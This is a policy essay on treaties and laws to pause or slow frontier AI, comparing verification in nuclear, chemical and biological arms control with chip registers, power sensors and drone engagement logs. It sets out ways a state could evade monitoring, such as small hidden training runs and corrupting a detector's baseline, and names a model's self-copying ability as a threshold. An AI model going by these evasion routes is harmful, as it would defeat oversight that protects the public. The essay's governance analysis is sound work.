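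One possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Loss is often expressed as perplexity, and better models score lower on both. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8 and its loss is the natural logarithm of 8, about 2.1. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI published his company's figures and proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss. Laboratories would promise not to pass each limit until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

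Loss is a better measure than compute in one important way, because a more efficient algorithm lowers the loss even if the number of operations stays the same. An employee of the testing organisation METR, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, made much the same point. But Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text and keep that text out of their training data.

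A cap on capability would therefore need direct tests as well, both during training and after each later improvement. The testers would need access to unreleased models, and they would have to set the limit well below the dangerous level in case the tests missed something. Such tests are getting harder to build. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure. The most workable design is probably a compute limit set before training, combined with capability tests that can stop a run even if it is within that limit. The MIRI draft has a simple version of this, since the technical body can inspect a model partway through training.

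### Bans with a condition attached

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 is far shorter than the MIRI draft. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably. Tens of thousands of people signed it within weeks. It is easy to sign because it has no thresholds, inspectors or penalties, but this gives a government little to enforce. It also doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

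A treaty could also require a halt only if AI crossed an agreed risk threshold. Governments would set the test and the response in advance, and companies would operate as normal unless a model failed. This design should appeal to sceptics, who expect the halt would never happen. In June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

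Scher and colleagues object to waiting for a warning, because AI could become dangerous before the tests detected it, and chips would meanwhile spread to more places. Their objection is strong if abilities appear suddenly but weaker if they grow gradually, because testers could then stop development at an early sign, such as a model completing three of the four steps in copying itself.

### Proposals to slow down without stopping

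In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which helps to explain why senior executives could sign.

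In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has. The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

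Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to help build later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wants to prevent a loop in which each AI quickly builds a better successor without people understanding how. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

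The estimated effect is small. Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated the rule in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The wait applies to each new model, so the delays accumulate, but researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both analyses use models from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they aren't independent. Lifland also assumed that the rule would apply to every small improvement. If it applied only to models with "significantly greater" abilities, a company could avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

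Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to driving slightly more slowly through fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. That is a fair criticism of the 14-day delay on its own. However, a company that has practised a short delay could more easily keep to a longer one, and the government's power to block a model could matter much more than any fixed delay.

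A different rule would limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. This would require defining which work counts, and Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress, because companies would have a strong incentive to relabel their projects. Some work is hard to classify, such as when an engineer uses AI to repair software that supports both a safety test and the next model.

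### Bills in Congress

The three main US proposals would all let the federal government block dangerous models, as Transformer reported in December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closest to a licensing system, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

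At the sixfold rate, algorithms would become about fifteen times as efficient in those 18 months, so any compute threshold in the bill would need revising before it took effect. The bills could provide the domestic powers that a treaty would require, since a government cannot promise other governments that it will block a model if it has no power to do so.

### What could run without human supervision

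| Proposal | What it would stop | What could still run unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Large training runs and prohibited research | Existing models, and training up to 10²² operations |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Development of superintelligence | Any AI short of it |
| Treaty with a risk threshold | AI that crosses the threshold | Everything else |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Nothing yet | Everything |
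| Amodei's plan | Models the government blocks; early use of new ones in AI research | New models on other work, and older models even in AI research |
| Bills in Congress | Models the government blocks; under the MONITOR Act, unapproved releases | Models the government has approved or not blocked |

None of these proposals contains a general duty of human control like the one in the Geneva text on autonomous weapons. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would check that a data centre was running an old model instead of training a new one, but nobody would have to supervise what the old model did. An agent could manage a company's accounts or write software all night without supervision. Amodei's plan comes closest because it aims to keep people involved in building AI, but its 90-day waiting period would not itself require anyone to supervise the new model's research afterwards.

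The exemption for existing models has become riskier since MIRI wrote the draft. Scher and colleagues judged that the AI models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A treaty signed now would therefore need rules on what models may do while they run, which Scher and colleagues expected to be more invasive than limits on training.

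### Lost benefits

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by keeping existing models, exempting narrow medical AI and encouraging research on uses such as drug discovery. But it would still rule out discoveries that only more capable general models could make, and Scher and colleagues accept that loss.

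Whether a halt is worth delaying AI's benefits depends heavily on the risk. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 30 million deaths a year, about half the world's total. A halt that removed a 10% chance of AI killing all eight billion people would save 800 million lives on average, about as many as a 27-year delay would lose. If the chance were 1%, a delay of less than three years would cancel the gain. This calculation assumes that the halt works and counts only people alive today. Including future generations would strengthen the case for a halt.

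Amodei and MIRI disagree less about the size of the danger than about whether developers can reduce it. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, well within the range that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. He opposes a pause because he thinks careful developers can make the risk very small, while MIRI thinks nobody yet knows how. Evidence that safety methods keep working as models become more capable would therefore do more to settle the argument than another survey of how dangerous experts think AI is.

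### Concentrated power

A treaty that lets the United States and China track chips, approve AI training and question scientists would give both governments a great deal of power. Other countries would be subject to limits that only those two could change. Either government could also misuse the monitoring at home, for example by declaring a critic's research prohibited.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. They suggest narrow powers, joint control and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close. Otherwise, the treaty would create new powers to prevent a concentration of power that may be distant or may never happen.

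A slowdown led by companies raises a similar concern. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Amodei's plan partly addresses this by giving a government agency the power to block models. He also wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

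Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* instead proposes that several countries jointly build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly what people can) and that their project have a monopoly. It would be modelled on Intelsat, the international body that once ran shared communications satellites. This arrangement would make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship, and the members would still get the technology. It would do little to address MIRI's concern that no builder, national or international, yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe.

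### Enforcement by force

The draft treaty's last resort could mean sabotaging or attacking a data centre. Scher and colleagues compare the danger of a superintelligence built by one outsider to the treaty to that of a mass nuclear exchange, and argue that states must treat it as seriously. They expect parties could usually shut down a data centre without much harm to people nearby.

That may be true of the data centre itself, but if it belonged to a nuclear-armed state, an attack could start the kind of war that the treaty's supporters also want to avoid. Article II increases this risk by presuming that an unauthorised training run is an attempt to build superintelligence, before anyone has established why it happened. The UN Charter also forbids force between states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The United States and China can each veto that authorisation,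 so neither would be likely to face an authorised attack.

The drafters' best reply is that a credible threat of force should rarely have to be carried out, since a government gains nothing from building a data centre it expects to lose. Dispute resolution and sanctions would also come first. The treaty would be safer if it required inspectors to confirm a breach and gave the accused state time to switch off its chips before anyone used force.

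### Defection

Axios describes the AI companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, a third country would catch up within perhaps a couple of years. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first.

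MIRI's proposal depends on convincing governments that superintelligence would kill its builders along with everyone else. A government that believed this would see nothing to gain from building it first, and would want to stop if it trusted the others to stop too. Inspections can ease the remaining problem of trust. But a government that believes it can control the technology still has a reason to cheat, and the incentive grows as its rivals fall further behind. Scher and colleagues concede that, as of mid-2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

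Under Lifland's plan, the United States would first pause AI research to gain time and show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. It would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. This limits what the United States could lose, but six months is very little time for such a negotiation. A shorter mutual pause would be easier to agree on, and each side could use it to test whether it could detect the other's large training runs.

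## Checking compliance: lessons from nuclear, chemical and biological arms control

A mutual pause would last only as long as each government could tell whether the other was still training large models. States have faced the problem of checking compliance with limits on other weapons for more than half a century, with uneven results. Inspectors have watched the destruction of every chemical weapon that governments declared. The treaty on biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, one of its main sponsors, secretly broke it for years.

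### Nuclear material: declare, measure, inspect

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Each state declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it, and inspectors check that the amounts at each plant add up. If a plant began the year with 500 kg of enriched uranium, received 200 kg and shipped out 150 kg, it should hold 550 kg. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, then use seals and cameras so that they needn't measure everything again on the next visit.

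In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that it aims to detect within a month the diversion of a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb.

If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times what the agency counts as enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also need cameras and seals to detect diversions that measurement could miss.

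A balanced account also doesn't show whether a state has material it never declared. The IAEA concluded that Iran had run an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s, and could not determine whether the material involved was still outside safeguards. Many states have since accepted an additional protocol that gives inspectors more access to look for hidden work. *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), an agency announcement republished by Energy Jobline, reports that the agency could conclude for only 75 of the 137 states with such a protocol in 2024 that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. The agency was still evaluating whether another 61 had undeclared material.

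Attacking a nuclear site can make it harder to account for the material there. After military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency told Iran that a check of its declared highly enriched uranium was overdue. By November, Iran had let inspectors back into undamaged facilities but had not reported on the material at the damaged ones. An attack on a data centre covered by an AI treaty could similarly leave inspectors unsure how many chips survived and where they were.

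### Chemical weapons: watching the destruction

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives each new member 30 days to declare its weapons and production sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then verifies their destruction. Inspectors stayed at the destruction plants throughout, with what the OPCW describes as unimpeded access, and monitored the work through cameras and plant records. Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. A plant in Kentucky destroyed the last declared munition, a rocket filled with sarin, on 7 July 2023.

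The chemical industry was a harder problem, because many weapons ingredients are also used to make products such as plastics and pesticides. According to the United Nations, states declare their relevant commercial production, open the plants to inspection and monitor transfers of certain toxic chemicals. The convention sorts the chemicals into three schedules, with the strictest rules for those that have few peaceful uses. An AI treaty could similarly use training compute to decide which data centres deserve the most attention.

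As with nuclear safeguards, the weak point is that states can leave things out of their declarations. The Indian think tank MP-IDSA (2021) notes that Syria may not have declared its whole stockpile. Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017, and in March 2018 someone used a nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state, but none did so in its first 25 years. Governments probably feared the embarrassment of accusing another state and finding nothing, so an AI treaty should not rely heavily on such inspections.

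### New START's counts and visits

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, in force from 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. The two countries exchanged data twice a year and notified each other of changes. Each could also inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the inspection rules were detailed enough to specify that inspectors could bring "two rolls of adhesive tape".

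The visits mattered because satellite images can show how many missile silos there are but not how many warheads each missile carries. Inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. A small sample was enough to make cheating risky. If Russia had put extra warheads on 5% of its missiles, inspectors checking one missile at random on each of ten visits a year would have had a 40% chance of finding an extra warhead within a year and a 79% chance within three.

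Under an earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured the neutrons that missiles gave off to tell apart types they could not distinguish by sight. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that experts on both sides could check such measurements against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent test for harmful behaviour. This is a stronger objection to verifying what a model would do than to counting the chips that train it.

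The visits stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sharing data, although it promised to respect the limits, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*. American intelligence could still rule out a large breach. But the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts that the State Department thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The department could not settle the question without inspectors.

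New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving US and Russian strategic weapons without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972. The Kremlin said in September that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). RT's *Рябков* (2026) reported that in November Russia's deputy foreign minister saw no grounds yet for early disarmament talks with the United States and China.

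Good inspection rules therefore did not protect the treaty when relations collapsed over Ukraine. The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's bases soon, and suggests that states agree to monitor each other's weapons by satellite instead. Satellite monitoring would be a poor substitute for inspections in AI, because the most important evidence is inside buildings, where satellites can't see it.

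### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975. It provides no way to verify compliance, as UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded its members (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme, much of it inside institutes that officially did civilian research. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the programme existed but had little proof until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992.

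Inspectors might have struggled to catch a secret biological weapons program. The fermenters that make vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a state that destroys its stockpile can regrow one from a small vial. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 because it thought inspections would miss cheating while exposing commercial and military secrets. AI companies would also object that inspections would expose their code and model weights.

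### What made some treaties easier to check

Much of the difference between these treaties comes from the technology itself.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Advanced AI | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Some ingredients | None | Specialised chips | None |
| Visible facilities | Mostly | Partly | Hardly | Large data centres only | Hardly |
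| Civilian use of the technology | Power, medicine | Most of industry | Medicine, food | Almost every industry | Drones, cameras, processors |
| Damage from one breach | A city | Usually local | Possibly a pandemic | Disputed, possibly global | Usually local |

The more damage a breach could do, the more thorough the checks have to be. In the 1980s American officials asked whether they could detect a militarily significant breach in time to respond to it. A few warheads above New START's later limit of 1,550 would not have been significant by that standard. But if MIRI is right about superintelligence, one hidden project could kill everyone, so the treaty it proposes would need much stricter checks than New START had.

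Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly optimistic about checking compliance with AI treaties, but his argument assumes that the development they cover needs thousands of specialised chips. He thinks that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed. States would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. They would also need to set up an incomplete system early, so that they could close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

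### The number of chips in a forbidden training run

Nvidia's H100 chip can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a reasonable estimate is 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, one chip would complete about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. Completing a run of 10²⁴ operations, the most that MIRI's draft treaty allows, in 100 days would take about 290 chips, and a run of 10²⁶ would take about 29,000.

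*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW), and the power figures below follow from that estimate.

| Operations | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Chips needed for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.3 MW | 79 |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 MW | 7,900 |

A site with 29,000 chips needs a large and distinctive cooling plant, and satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW if nobody is hiding them. But 290 chips would fit in three shipping containers with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 MW. If inspectors visited 3,000 a year, roughly the number of verification activities the IAEA carries out annually, they could need up to ten years to visit them all.

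A cheat willing to take longer would need fewer chips. Over a full year, 10²⁶ operations would take only 7,900 chips, too few for satellites to detect reliably. A cheat would also need fewer chips if each one were faster. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, which implies that each does two and a half times as much useful work as assumed here. At that rate, the 100-day figures would fall to about 116 and 11,600 chips.

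Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold yearly gain from better algorithms. At that rate, a run that takes 29,000 chips now would take about 4,800 in a year and 800 in two. Satellites could therefore stop being a reliable check on today's largest runs within about a year of a treaty's signature, unless the treaty also slowed research. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as the threshold falls.

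### Finding the chips

A register of chips is AI's closest equivalent to accounting for nuclear material. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is feasible for new chips. Besides TSMC and ASML, the main companies to monitor would be SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the only makers of the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. A government could not secretly build a replacement for this industry in the near future.

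The chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A government that had gathered them all could do more than thirty runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. It is very unlikely that any government has done so, but 290 chips are a tiny fraction of a million. A treaty limit of 10²⁴ would therefore depend on governments declaring their existing chips honestly when they joined.

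Satellite searches for data centres rely mostly on spotting cooling equipment. A building of 2,000 square metres can hold 10,000 chips, but it needs an array of cooling towers, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have even one. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres. In one test, it found all those above 10 MW and missed all four below 10 MW. This fits the cooling explanation, though four is a small sample.

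A government trying to hide a site could do better than these figures suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the larger ones would be hard to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines heat, sound and images as ways to find data centres on the seabed. It is still unclear whether anyone could train a frontier model in one.

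Electricity records are another clue, because a data centre draws steady power day and night. But cryptocurrency mines and cold stores do too, and a load of 0.3 MW is not unusual for a commercial building. The local utility also has to cooperate, and it may not if its own government is cheating.

### Checking a declared data centre

Once inspectors know where the chips are, the simplest check is to confirm that the chips are switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort, since it works even if nobody can tell what the chips were doing. But it would end every permitted use, such as running existing models for hospitals. A treaty that allows those uses needs a way to distinguish them from training.

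*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Several used together would be much harder to fool than any one alone. However, the analysis covers projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it does not cover a 290-chip run.

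The power sensors have the most encouraging recent result. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, placed a coil around a chip's supply cable and recorded 23.4 hours of its current while the chip was idle, training or answering requests. A program that had learned only from recordings of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways.

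Kimpson also demonstrated a serious weakness in the method. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the permitted work, the program learns to treat training as normal and can miss it later. Inspectors would therefore need to control that first recording. They would also need to repeat the experiment across a whole data centre with a realistic mix of customers and software.

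*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another device, a gateway that stores a fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a cluster, so that the operator cannot later change its account of which data it used. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work on a computer that both governments trust and compare the results. The gateway is still a schematic design, and it would not help inspectors find chips that the operator never declared.

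Checks built into the hardware could be the most precise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design in which a second processor, sealed in with the AI chip, records how much computation the chip does. If someone breaks the seal, the processor wipes its secrets and permanently blows its own fuses. The hard part is trusting the supplier, because China would have to believe that American chips had no hidden functions, and the United States would have to believe the same of Chinese chips. Some existing chips are also too insecure for this design and might need replacing.

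Inspectors could also compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done, much as nuclear inspectors balance a plant's accounts. Measurement error would matter here too. In a data centre with 29,000 chips, a 1% error equals the work of 290 chips, enough to hide a run of 10²⁴ operations every 100 days. Accounting could therefore be used to check compliance with a limit of 10²⁶ well before it could be used for MIRI's limit.

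Monitoring the large data centres would still limit what a cheat could achieve with a small hidden one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that someone who developed a forbidden method in secret would want to use it on the largest clusters available, which are the monitored ones. Inspectors who reviewed the training there for unfamiliar methods might notice it.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

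In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) expect whistleblowers and interviews to be critical if states need verification soon, because neither requires new technology. They work best against large projects. Suppose everyone who knows about a hidden site has an independent 2% chance of reporting it each year. The chance that at least one person reports it within a year is 64% if 50 people know and 10% if five do.

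The Soviet biological programme is a reason to be careful with such estimates. It employed tens of thousands of people, yet about fifteen years passed before a senior scientist exposed it. In a country where informers risk prison and harm to their families, the chance per person of informing can be far below 2%. A treaty could offer informers asylum and money, but it would still get more reports from open societies than from closed ones.

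### What inspectors could use now

| Method | What it could establish | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | In use |
| Visits to declared sites | How many chips there are, and whether they are on | Usable now, with permission |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites and false declarations | Usable now |
| Chip register | Where new chips go | Sales records exist, but no international register |
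| Sensors on power cables | Whether a chip is training a model | Early experiments |
| Network gateways | What data a cluster used | Design stage |
| Checks built into chips | What a chip computed | Some security features exist; versions that rival states could trust do not |

States could therefore soon begin to check a limit on the very largest training runs, mostly with old methods. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress. American, Chinese and other researchers also say in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and they call for more testing with governments and companies. The American and Chinese governments could start with one data centre each, where engineers try to cheat and inspectors try to catch them. This would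 be useful even if neither government accepted any limit on its AI.

### A drone that changes with an update

Autonomous weapons are harder to check than data centres. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) predicts that any detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons would face severe political challenges.

Suppose an army owns 1,000 drones, each with a camera, a small processor, a radio and an explosive charge. At first an operator chooses every target, but then the army installs a software update that lets the drones choose. An inspector would count the same 1,000 drones before and after the update. Reading the software would show who chose the targets at the time of the inspection, but it would also reveal how the drones recognise targets and resist jamming, which an enemy would want to know. The army could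 also install a different version once the inspector had left. A chip register would not help, because an ordinary commercial processor can run the software.

Outsiders could sometimes guess from how an army fights whether its drones choose their own targets. If 200 operators have 5,000 drones in the air at once, they are probably not choosing each target individually. Drones that keep attacking under heavy jamming are also suspicious. But in both cases the army could have programmed the targets before launch, and that would not make the drones autonomous weapons under the Geneva definition.

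On the other hand, a treaty on autonomous weapons could work with weaker checks than a treaty on superintelligence. A few dozen illegal drones would rarely decide a war, and a breach large enough to matter would be hard to hide because it would involve many soldiers and suppliers, and the enemy would capture some of the machines. The exception is a prohibited software update that a state prepares for its whole drone fleet and installs on the first day of a war, which peacetime inspections would not reliably reveal.

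### Engagement logs and shared legal reviews

Inspectors cannot tell much from the drone itself, so another approach is to check individual attacks afterwards. Each weapon would record what its sensors detected, who approved the target and when. The US Senate committee's defence bill would require a log of targeting data, but only for American use. A treaty would need a way to convince other countries that nobody had edited the log.

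A standard technique from cryptography could do part of this. Soon after an attack, the army would compute a hash of the log and deposit it with an international body. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and altering the file in any way would produce a completely different one. The hash reveals nothing about the log's contents. If another state later claimed that a drone had chosen its own target, the army could show the original log to a few cleared investigators, who would check that it matched the hash.

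This would stop an army from rewriting a log after an accusation, but the weapon could still record a false approval unless its recorder was tamper-proof. An army could also withhold the hashes for attacks it wanted to hide, and investigators would then need other evidence of which weapon had carried them out. Even an accurate log can show that an operator pressed a button at 14:03 without showing whether the operator had looked at the picture. If it also recorded how long each image was on the screen, investigators could at least identify operators who approved targets every few seconds.

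Sharing legal reviews is a more modest proposal, and the Geneva text already encourages states to exchange review practices. The United States carries out such reviews even though it is not a party to the protocol that requires them, according to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020). A government could publish the questions its lawyers ask, the kinds of test it demands and the changes that trigger a new review without revealing a weapon's weaknesses. This would help a careful army that lacks experience, but it would do little to catch a dishonest one, because a government could publish an excellent procedure and then ignore it.

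### A ban that relies on stigma

Some supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons reply that treaties can work without inspection, because governments do not want to be seen using an outlawed weapon. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that no outside authority can force states to obey an arms control treaty, so states mostly rely on reciprocity. It counts the bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers among the successes, and neither relied on anything like nuclear safeguards.

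Poison gas is a good test of this view. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war but provided for no inspectors. In the Second World War, the main armies in Europe held large stocks of gas but did not use them against each other on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation probably mattered at least as much as stigma, since Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, where the victims could not retaliate with gas. Iraq did the same to Iran in the 1980s.

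Stigma also works only if someone notices the breach. Gas leaves distinctive injuries, and doctors can identify the chemical in a victim's blood. A person killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as one killed by a remotely controlled drone, so a government could break the ban and deny it with little risk. Stigma would probably have more effect on the companies that make the weapons, because they need customers, investors and engineers. They could hardly advertise that a drone hunts people on its own if that were illegal.

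If a ban had been in force when Kargu-2 drones were used in Libya, the forces that used them could have denied breaking it by claiming that an operator had picked every target, and the UN panel's description would not have disproved this. Sealed logs would have let those forces prove that claim if it was true, and a refusal to open the logs would have given other governments a reason to doubt it.
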